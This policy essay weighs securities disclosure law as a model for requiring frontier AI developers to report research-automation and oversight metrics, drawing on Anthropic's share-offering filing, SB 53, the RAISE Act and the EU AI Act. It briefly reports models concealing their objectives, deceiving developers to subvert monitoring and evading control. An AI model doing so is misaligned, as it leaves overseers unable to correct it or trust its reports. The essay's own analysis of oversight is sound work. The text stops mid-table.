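# What securities disclosure law teaches about mandating AI research automation metrics

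## What research automation metrics are and how securities disclosure works

Research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. Research automation metrics describe how much of this work AI does, or how that affects the pace and oversight of AI development. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish such metrics, including the share of their code that AI writes and the hours that AI agents run for each hour a researcher works. Each developer largely decides which metrics to publish, how to define them and when to release them.

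US securities law offers a long precedent for replacing that discretion with a legal duty. Since the 1930s, it has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish accounts and reports in a standard form, with an outside check on the annual numbers and penalties for misleading readers. The precedent is imperfect because securities law was developed to protect investors, deals mostly with money, and covers thousands of companies, whereas AI has only a handful.

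### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a new training technique or a guess at what causes some odd behaviour in a model, and decide which deserve attention. They then design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Running an experiment can be as simple as executing the code, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyse the results, and the analysis informs the next round of ideas.

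AI developers categorise their research and development work differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the maker of ChatGPT uses AI in its own research, lists six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a similar account from the developer of the Claude models, uses two broad categories. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

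AI has moved into these stages unevenly. OpenAI classified the output of its coding agents and found that research and infrastructure code was the dominant category in January 2026. By August, other uses had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in choosing goals. A figure on code therefore covers only part of the process, since a developer could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code even if people still make nearly all the decisions about direction.

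### Extent, acceleration and oversight

Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for how much of the research AI does, how much faster AI progress goes as a result, and how well people can still oversee the process. They separate these easily confused quantities because a change in one does not determine how the others change.

Take extent and acceleration first. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so that 2 means twice as fast. It can stay low even where AI does most of the work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, explain one reason with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work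 and does it *s* times as fast, while the rest goes on at the old pace. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that 80% instantly, the process runs only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the mix of work stays fixed. Neither assumption holds in real research. Agents work in parallel with people, and Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" in which researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In another of their models, the remaining bottlenecks soon disappear and progress compounds. The same figure for the extent of automation is compatible with all of these possibilities.

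Output per person is also a poor proxy for speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the acceleration of staff labour at about 1.55 times, a guess it labelled as low in confidence and precision. Even that figure does not measure how much AI progress speeds up, because experiments also need computing power, which faster staff do not create. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its own numbers, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

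Conversely, a developer's report that its research is "not yet automated" does not show that progress is continuing at its old speed. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Oversight is harder to define. Chan and colleagues describe it as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. They care most about the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments than reviewers can read, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. It can also narrow the gap, since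 agents leave extensive logs and AI can help with the reviewing. Anthropic tested this on past incidents on claude.ai and found that, if Claude had automatically reviewed every code change, it would have spotted about one in three of the bugs responsible.

A company may have enough reviewers and good monitoring tools for oversight but still skip reviews to save time. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading metrics in combination. For example, if AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work also rise, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

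### Who wants the figures, and who has them

Toner and colleagues give two main reasons why outsiders should be concerned. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if progress speeds up, companies, governments and the public have less time to respond to each new capability. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway version of this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation. Toner and colleagues also warn that research could accelerate greatly in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

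Policymakers could use the figures to decide when to intervene. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional policy. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push resources away from those activities. This policy cannot work without measurements to compare with the thresholds. OpenAI has argued that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

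Better metrics may not settle the dispute over whether AI capabilities will explode or plateau. The workshop's participants found that each side can explain away contrary evidence. People who expect an explosion can treat it as a problem that better tools will soon fix, and people who expect a plateau can treat it as easy progress before the next obstacle. The metrics would still show whether AI had taken on a given kind of task, or whether review was falling behind.

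Outsiders can collect only a little of this information themselves. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, reveal a good deal about capability but cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The evidence for that is in a developer's code repositories, agent logs, staff records and allocation of computing power. Outside researchers can estimate headcount and the broad distribution of computing power from public sources, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but not how often a person corrected an agent last month. Developers also usually use new models internally before releasing them, so the public gets even the capability results late.

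Giving outside assessors access to a company does not fully solve the problem, because the company can still limit what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not retrace most of the reasoning.

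### Motives in both directions

A company's motives matter when only it holds the evidence for what it reports. In selective, narrative-driven reporting, a company chooses which figures to publish, how to define them and when to release them according to the story they support, though every figure may be correct. Toner and colleagues list this as one of three reasons why voluntary releases are patchy. The other two are more innocent. Companies lack incentives to spend heavily on collecting the data, and some of it is commercially sensitive, so a missing figure does not prove that a company is withholding it to protect its story.

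AI developers have a familiar motive to overstate how much of their research is automated, because investors pay for growth and able researchers want to work where progress is fastest. Chan and colleagues expect developers to share strong results on tests of AI research ability for marketing and recruiting, and to withhold weak results or report them selectively. The stakes are higher when a company sells shares. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, closely reads the company's share-offering document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. If that is right, a rising automation figure is evidence about the value of the shares.

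The timing of a release can suggest a company's motive but cannot establish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released its figures on code and productivity in June 2026, as it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. But in the same release, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in AI development and conceded that its headline measure of code output almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its figures alongside an essay in which its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. High figures can support a fundraising pitch or a plea for regulation, and readers cannot tell from the figures alone which one the publisher intended.

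Developers have a motive to understate research automation because of rules, including rules they have written for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or events oblige it to take precautions, and several frameworks already treat automated AI research as a trigger. Those precautions can disrupt a developer's work. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities under its framework, and it confined the model to more secure research environments. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, although other models took up about 85% of what was freed. That trigger concerned cyberattacks, but a developer close to an automation threshold would face the same kind of disruption and would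 benefit from a lower estimate of its automation. The possibility that regulators will impose further duties adds to the incentive.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much latitude developers have to produce a reassuring estimate. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It found that the staff survey behind the argument gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. These flaws don't show that Anthropic wanted a low number, but a developer that did could use a survey like this to support one.

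Even a single experiment can give a developer reasons to skew the results in either direction. Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI working alone with teams of people and AI. If the mixed teams do much better, the result could undercut marketing claims about AI agents. If AI alone does better, it could stir public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable acceleration. Because the likely direction of the error depends on the audience, readers can't correct for it by marking every figure down, as they could if developers always exaggerated.

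### The parts of US securities disclosure

Congress built the system in two statutes after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of securities to the public. Unless an exemption applies, a company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that administers both statutes. The statement describes the company's business, finances and management, and the risks of buying its shares. SEC staff review it and send comments, and the company amends it in response, but the agency does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1, the usual form for a first offering, and it filed publicly in October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway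 AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and governs shares once they trade. A listed US company files an annual report on Form 10-K, with full financial statements and a discussion of its business and risks, and a shorter quarterly report on Form 10-Q. It also files a current report on Form 8-K, generally within four business days of specified events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. A private company with few shareholders does not have to file any of these.

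The figures in a company's financial statements follow accounting standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the SEC recognises. These standards determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. Managers have some judgement in applying them but cannot choose their own definitions. An outside auditor examines the annual statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly under those standards. The opinion does not cover every number a company reports. Many companies also publish key performance indicators, which are operating figures, such as active users, that they define themselves and that no accounting standard governs. Research automation metrics are much more like these indicators than like revenue.

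Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the 1934 Act, prohibits fraud by any person in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It covers false statements of material fact (roughly, a fact important to investors) and half-truths, which mislead by omission. It applies to formal filings, but also to press releases, blog posts, and the shares of private companies. Both the SEC and investors can enforce it. An investor who sues must prove, among other things, scienter (intent or recklessness) and a financial loss that the deception caused. The rule creates no general duty to publish, so a company that says nothing does not break it unless another rule required the company to speak. The filing requirements matter so much because they create that duty.

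### Limits of the comparison

Securities disclosure serves investors. In its share-offering document, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In the passage Ortutay quotes, it describes the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". That perspective is right for investors but too narrow for everyone else. A widening oversight gap might not affect the share price, or the price might rise if buyers like the speed of development. Investors who distrust a company can sell its shares or pay less for them, and those it defrauds can sue for their losses. People who own no shares have neither option, though AI development affects them too.

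Money also gives accounts a common unit, so revenue and costs can be added up across divisions, compared across companies, and checked against bank records. Automation metrics have no common unit. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of model research and development at Anthropic, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Neither figure can be converted into the other. The companies also disagree about what recursive self-improvement is. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The work being measured changes too. As AI takes over coding, people may shift towards checking experiments, so a percentage of "the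 work" may refer to different tasks from one year to the next.

Thousands of companies file with the SEC, so an analyst can compare a retailer with other retailers, and researchers can test statistically whether a new rule changed behaviour. There are too few frontier AI developers for either. Small numbers also make it harder to protect secrets by publishing only totals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially and possibly release them as industry-wide aggregates, but in a group of three or four, each company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about its rivals. Close inspection, however, is more practical with a small group, whereas the SEC could not station people inside every company that files a 10-K. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to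 embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

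## Deciding whether a new reporting duty is needed

Anthropic invited outside evaluators voluntarily and could stop doing so. A legal duty would be harder to abandon, but complying with it and enforcing it would cost money. A drafter should therefore first establish what existing law requires companies to report and what they would publish without a law. As of December 2026, frontier developers must report on risk to several regulators, and some of those reports probably touch on research automation. But no US federal, California, New York or EU law requires a developer to publish a research automation metric.

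### What AI laws already require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

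The provision most relevant to research automation also applies between releases. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the state. A company that had handed most of its experiments to AI agents would have good reason to discuss that in the summary.

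Even so, an official could read every summary without learning how much of the research AI does. SB 53 does not specify any figures a summary must contain. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Faster AI progress is not on the list, so a developer could honestly report little catastrophic risk from internal use in a year when its pace of research doubled. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot find out whether they mention automation.

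SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. This duty suits sudden events, but a gradual rise in the share of work that agents do, or a gradual fall in the share that people review, would never trigger it.

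New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amended act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and make rules. The office might be able to require reports to include automation figures without a new statute.

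The EU AI Act covers more of a developer's internal assessments. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show they comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before placing it on the market, and to keep that report up to date. They must consider whether a model can automate AI research and development when they look for systemic risks. They also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk tier in their framework.

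These commitments come closer to research automation than SB 53 does, but they concern what a model can do. A report could describe a model's scores on research tasks in detail without saying what share of the company's experiments the model runs. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the act applies to a model used only inside the company. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

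The US federal government briefly began building a reporting system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training very large models to report their training activities and safety test results to the Department of Commerce, and in September 2024 the department proposed making those reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill, now before Congress, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply information on request. Because the programme is built around testing models, its officials might never ask how a developer's own staff work. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early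 January 2027 will lapse.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A drafter who builds on SB 53 or RAISE accepts the risk that a court will strike down that law or Congress will preempt it.

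For developers above the thresholds, the gap is mostly in what the reports contain. California already receives a periodic summary about internal use, and adding a short list of defined metrics to it would be a much smaller step than creating a new reporting system. The metrics would go to a state agency, and the public would see them only if the legislature also changed the confidentiality rule.

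### What Anthropic's share offering revealed

Securities law could fill part of the gap for companies that sell shares to the public. The SEC's required disclosure items do not mention research automation, so companies disclose facts about it under general headings, such as the material factors that make an investment risky and the trends that managers expect to affect results. Anthropic's offering shows how much information those headings can elicit.

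Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, almost five months after the confidential draft. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. The company warned that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

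These admissions are serious, but they are vaguer than what Anthropic had published voluntarily. In June, according to Fortune, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), LeMagIT's French report on the filing, gives the share as 90% in its headline. A company has a reason to use words rather than numbers in its risk factors, since a general warning stays accurate longer than a number.

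In 15 days, Anthropic twice revised a paragraph about a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company meets this threshold if AI contributes to a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions of the paragraph.

| Date in 2026 | On noticing acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred | No statement that the threshold was near |
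| 2 November | Anthropic had already failed to identify one in time in the past | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had designated no current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | Same admission as on 2 November | Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The public seems to have first learned of the determination from the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card covers one model and the determination covers the company's expected course. But someone who followed only the safety documents would have seen only the more reassuring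 statement.

Anthropic also disclosed some of its plans in the November amendments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November version, the company wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its framework to keep people in control of frontier development.

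Anthropic left out the size of the effect, so an investor who wanted a rate of progress had to get it from an outside evaluator. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had read the unredacted version and calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. On 5 November, between the two amendments, AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier.

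The financial figures in the same amendments are far more precise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, an operating loss of $567 million, and purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Within a week, Anthropic updated its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. It also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which is a key performance indicator rather than an accounting figure. So the lack of an accounting standard does not by itself explain why Anthropic left out a figure for acceleration. Investors have long expected software companies to report retention, but no comparable custom exists for the pace of AI research.

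The conditions for disclosure were about as favourable as securities law can make them. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $64 billion at the top of the range, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Errors in a document used to sell that many shares can be very expensive. The cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy, so the SEC's review is not an endorsement of Anthropic's account of its own acceleration.

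Readers disagreed about how the document was slanted. IT之家 mentions the sceptical view that a share-offering document is partly promotional, and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be a sales pitch. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Readers cannot test either view without the underlying estimates.

These updates will also probably slow once the shares trade. A company must keep its prospectus accurate until it sells the shares, so it has a reason to revise a paragraph within days. Once the shares trade, it updates its risk factors in quarterly and annual reports, and crossing an AI capability threshold is not among the events that require a current report between them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such a company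 to report on that purpose at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, and by default the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

Investors may also learn less about AI research from a company that has many other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising. A change in how Google develops its models might matter too little to Alphabet's shareholders to appear in a filing, even if it mattered as much to the public as the same change at Anthropic.

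### A developer that is still private

OpenAI has no public shareholders, and Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026) reported in October that its listing was now expected next year. Until it lists, OpenAI need not publish risk factors, quarterly accounts or any explanation of how its operations are changing. Its investors can negotiate privately for information, and the public has no right to see what they receive. SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply to OpenAI whether or not it is listed, because their coverage depends on computing power and revenue, or on the model's capabilities.

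OpenAI has nevertheless published a good deal about research automation, in some respects more than Anthropic put in its filing, but it has no duty to explain the figures or keep publishing them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that AI spending per researcher had accelerated sharply in late July. His best guess was that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He had to guess because OpenAI did not have to give the reason, whereas a listed company must explain material changes in its revenue and costs alongside its accounts. OpenAI could also drop the figure next year, or define "researcher" differently, and no filing rule would require it to tell anyone.

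A duty that applied only to listed companies would therefore not cover a leading developer while it stayed private, and would give others a small reason to delay going public. AI statutes already use a better test, based on the scale of the models and the company.

### Would the market supply the figures anyway?

Economists have a strong argument that good companies will disclose without a mandate and that bad ones can't hide by staying silent. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is poor. This process is called unravelling.

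Suppose eight developers each know what percentage of their AI-written code a person reviews. Two review 80%, two 60%, two 40% and two 20%. Investors will pay $1 per share for each percentage point of code reviewed. They know how many developers are at each level, but not which ones.

If all eight stay silent, investors pay the average, $50. The developers at 80% and 60% are worth more than that, so they publish. Investors now know that a silent developer is at 40% or 20%, so they pay $30. The developers at 40% then publish to get their $40. Only the developers at 20% are left, and they gain nothing by staying silent because investors pay $20 for their shares. Investors have learned every figure without any law except one against lying.

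Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how the process stops when a company might be silent simply because it has nothing to report. If one developer at each level in the example has never measured its review rate, those four cannot publish it. If the other developers at 80% and 60% publish, six remain silent: the four that have not measured, whose true rates average 50%, and the two that have measured 40% and 20%. The average true rate of the six is (80 + 60 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 20) / 6, or about 43%.

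Investors therefore pay about $43 for a silent developer. The developer that has measured 40% would get only $40 by publishing, so it keeps quiet, and so does the one at 20%. $43 is the correct average price for the silent companies, but investors cannot tell which of them have an innocent reason for silence.

The more developers are silent because they have not measured, the more others can hide unfavourable results by staying silent too. If only one developer in ten at each level had failed to measure, the average for the silent group would fall to about 29%. The developers that had measured 40% would then publish, and only those at 20% would still gain from silence. This suggests a lighter option than compulsory publication: a rule could require developers to measure a few specified quantities and state publicly that they have done so. That would remove the most common excuse for silence,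 though some others would remain, and market pressure would lead more developers to publish.

AI developers have many of those excuses for not disclosing research automation metrics. As Toner and colleagues found, the data is costly to collect and some of it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's first filing raised the same problem with ordinary accounts. It stopped at the end of June, and some people accused the company of hiding its third quarter. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short a time to prepare full results to the required standard. Anthropic added the results a week later, including the operating loss. The dispute ended quickly because everyone knew which figures were missing and that accounting rules would soon require the company to disclose them. No rule sets a date by which a developer must disclose its review rate.

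Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which figures are good. In the example, investors all want more review, but an automation figure that pleases investors may alarm a regulator. Silence then no longer implies the worst case, because each audience has a different worst case. Published figures must also mean the same thing at every company. If developers can define "review" as they like, a developer at 40% can choose a definition that gives 70%.

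Evidence from other markets suggests that unravelling is only partial. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in US supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Almost all the low-fat dressings had carried labels voluntarily, as the theory predicts, but many of the others had not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required them to disclose their fat content. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels should have had little effect on sales.

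Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people infer bad news from silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory experiment, one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers consistently overestimated the withheld numbers. Professional investors may be more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but the wider public, which has the most reason to worry about oversight of AI research, cannot punish a silent company through its share price.

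### Do mandates change what companies do?

A mandate might produce more figures without changing conduct. Early research on US securities law was discouraging. *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (Benston, 1973) compared companies that had already published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that the Act forced to do so, and found no measurable benefit to investors. However, all of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange, which already had its own disclosure rules.

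*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, uses a better test. Until 1964, federal reporting duties applied to companies listed on an exchange but generally not to those traded over the counter, through dealers. Congress then extended the duties to the larger over-the-counter companies, and the paper compares the affected companies with listed companies that had been reporting for years. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of comparable listed companies. In the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply, the excess return was about 3.5%.

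Investors evidently valued the requirements. The paper attributes this to managers concentrating on shareholder value once they had to disclose, although it could not determine how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders. For AI, this supports the view that compulsory reports can discipline managers when voluntary ones have not. But shareholders push a company towards whatever raises its share price, which might include faster research with less review.

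*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, a 2017 paper by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, studies mine safety. It comes closer to the AI case because it concerns harm to people other than investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine safety regulator already posted every mine's citations and accidents on its website, so the new rule gave the public almost no new information and only put existing information in front of a different audience.

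The study compared mines belonging to SEC-reporting companies with mines belonging to other owners, before and after the rule. Safety enforcement had tightened everywhere after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have credited the disclosure rule with the effect of that enforcement. At the mines covered by the rule, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners improved safety by slowing work down. Evidence from share prices and mutual fund holdings suggests that greater awareness among investors is a plausible explanation for these changes.

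The mine-safety findings are the best evidence that moving AI developers' figures from blog posts into formal reports could matter even if the figures stayed the same. The parallel is imperfect, though, because government inspectors issued the mine citations under common rules, whereas AI developers produce and define their own figures. It is also clear that fewer injuries are better, but not whether a higher or lower share of AI-written code is better. A developer that had to report its review rate might increase review, as the mine owners increased safety, but one that had to report only its share of AI-written code wouldn't know which way to change it.

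The same Dodd-Frank Act produced a much less successful mandate. Companies that use tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold must investigate whether these minerals come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion initially and then $207 million to $609 million a year. Companies filed their first reports in 2014, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a representative sample. It found that 67% of the companies that had looked into their supply chains could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, which the law was meant to reveal.

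The GAO estimated that the share of companies able to report whether their minerals came from the region rose from 30% in the first year to 49% in the second, and later reviews found that it then levelled off. In a review published in October 2024, the GAO found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. It did find that the rule was associated with more violence around small gold mines, partly because armed groups had turned to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals.

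The mine owners had reliable records of their own conduct and could act on them directly. The companies filing conflict-minerals reports had to ask suppliers about other suppliers, often many steps away from any mine, and had little power over armed groups. AI developers are more like the mine owners, since they have the relevant code and logs and employ the relevant staff. A drafter can make use of this by asking for facts that the developer controls and records, such as how many AI-written changes a person reviewed. A duty to report a model's eventual effect on society would repeat the mistake of the minerals rule. As with the shift to gold, a developer could also respond to a metric on one kind of work by moving the risk into work that the metric does not cover.

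### Who would use the reports?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They examine disclosures to borrowers, patients, website users and others who face unfamiliar decisions, and conclude that these usually fail. People do not read the documents, cannot understand them, or cannot use them to make a better choice. Each new disclosure also leaves people less attention for the others. They argue that simplifying the documents helps little because the decisions themselves are complex.

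They also explain why lawmakers keep passing such rules. A disclosure mandate seems cheap, offends few people and lets a legislature show it has responded to a problem, which may reduce the pressure to do something more effective. That criticism applies strongly to AI. A legislature worried about recursive self-improvement could require an annual table of automation metrics, declare the matter dealt with, and give nobody the authority to act when the numbers became alarming.

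The usual reply is that disclosure can work even when hardly anyone reads it. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), found that investors requested the average company's annual report from the SEC's online database only about 28 times on the day of filing and the day after. Share prices still respond to what the reports contain, because a few analysts and fund managers read them closely and trade on what they find. Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman described this mechanism in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984). Ordinary shareholders benefit from the work of these analysts and fund managers without reading the reports themselves.

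Intermediaries of this kind already exist for AI. Within three weeks of Anthropic's first filing, Zinner had compared the successive versions and found changes of a few words. IT之家 observed that most outside attention had gone to the new financial results while the statement about self-improvement was in the small print, but a few careful readers were enough to find it.

Securities analysts have clients who pay for their work and can act on it the same day by buying or selling. The readers of AI safety disclosures are mostly nonprofit evaluators, journalists and individual commentators, whom a developer can ignore. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compared a range of transparency policies and found that they worked best when the information became part of decisions users were already making, and when companies then noticed and responded to those users'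 choices. By that test, the reader of an automation report should have a decision to make. The Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office and the EU's AI Office already receive reports from developers. Before adding metrics to those reports, a drafter should be able to say which of these offices would read the figures, what its staff would do if each figure changed, and whether they have the legal power to do it.

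## Choosing and defining the metrics

Officials who read automation reports need figures that developers can collect at reasonable cost and that mean the same thing from quarter to quarter. Chan and colleagues propose the fullest list of candidates, with 14 metrics grouped by how a developer would gather the data.

| Group | Metric | What the developer records |
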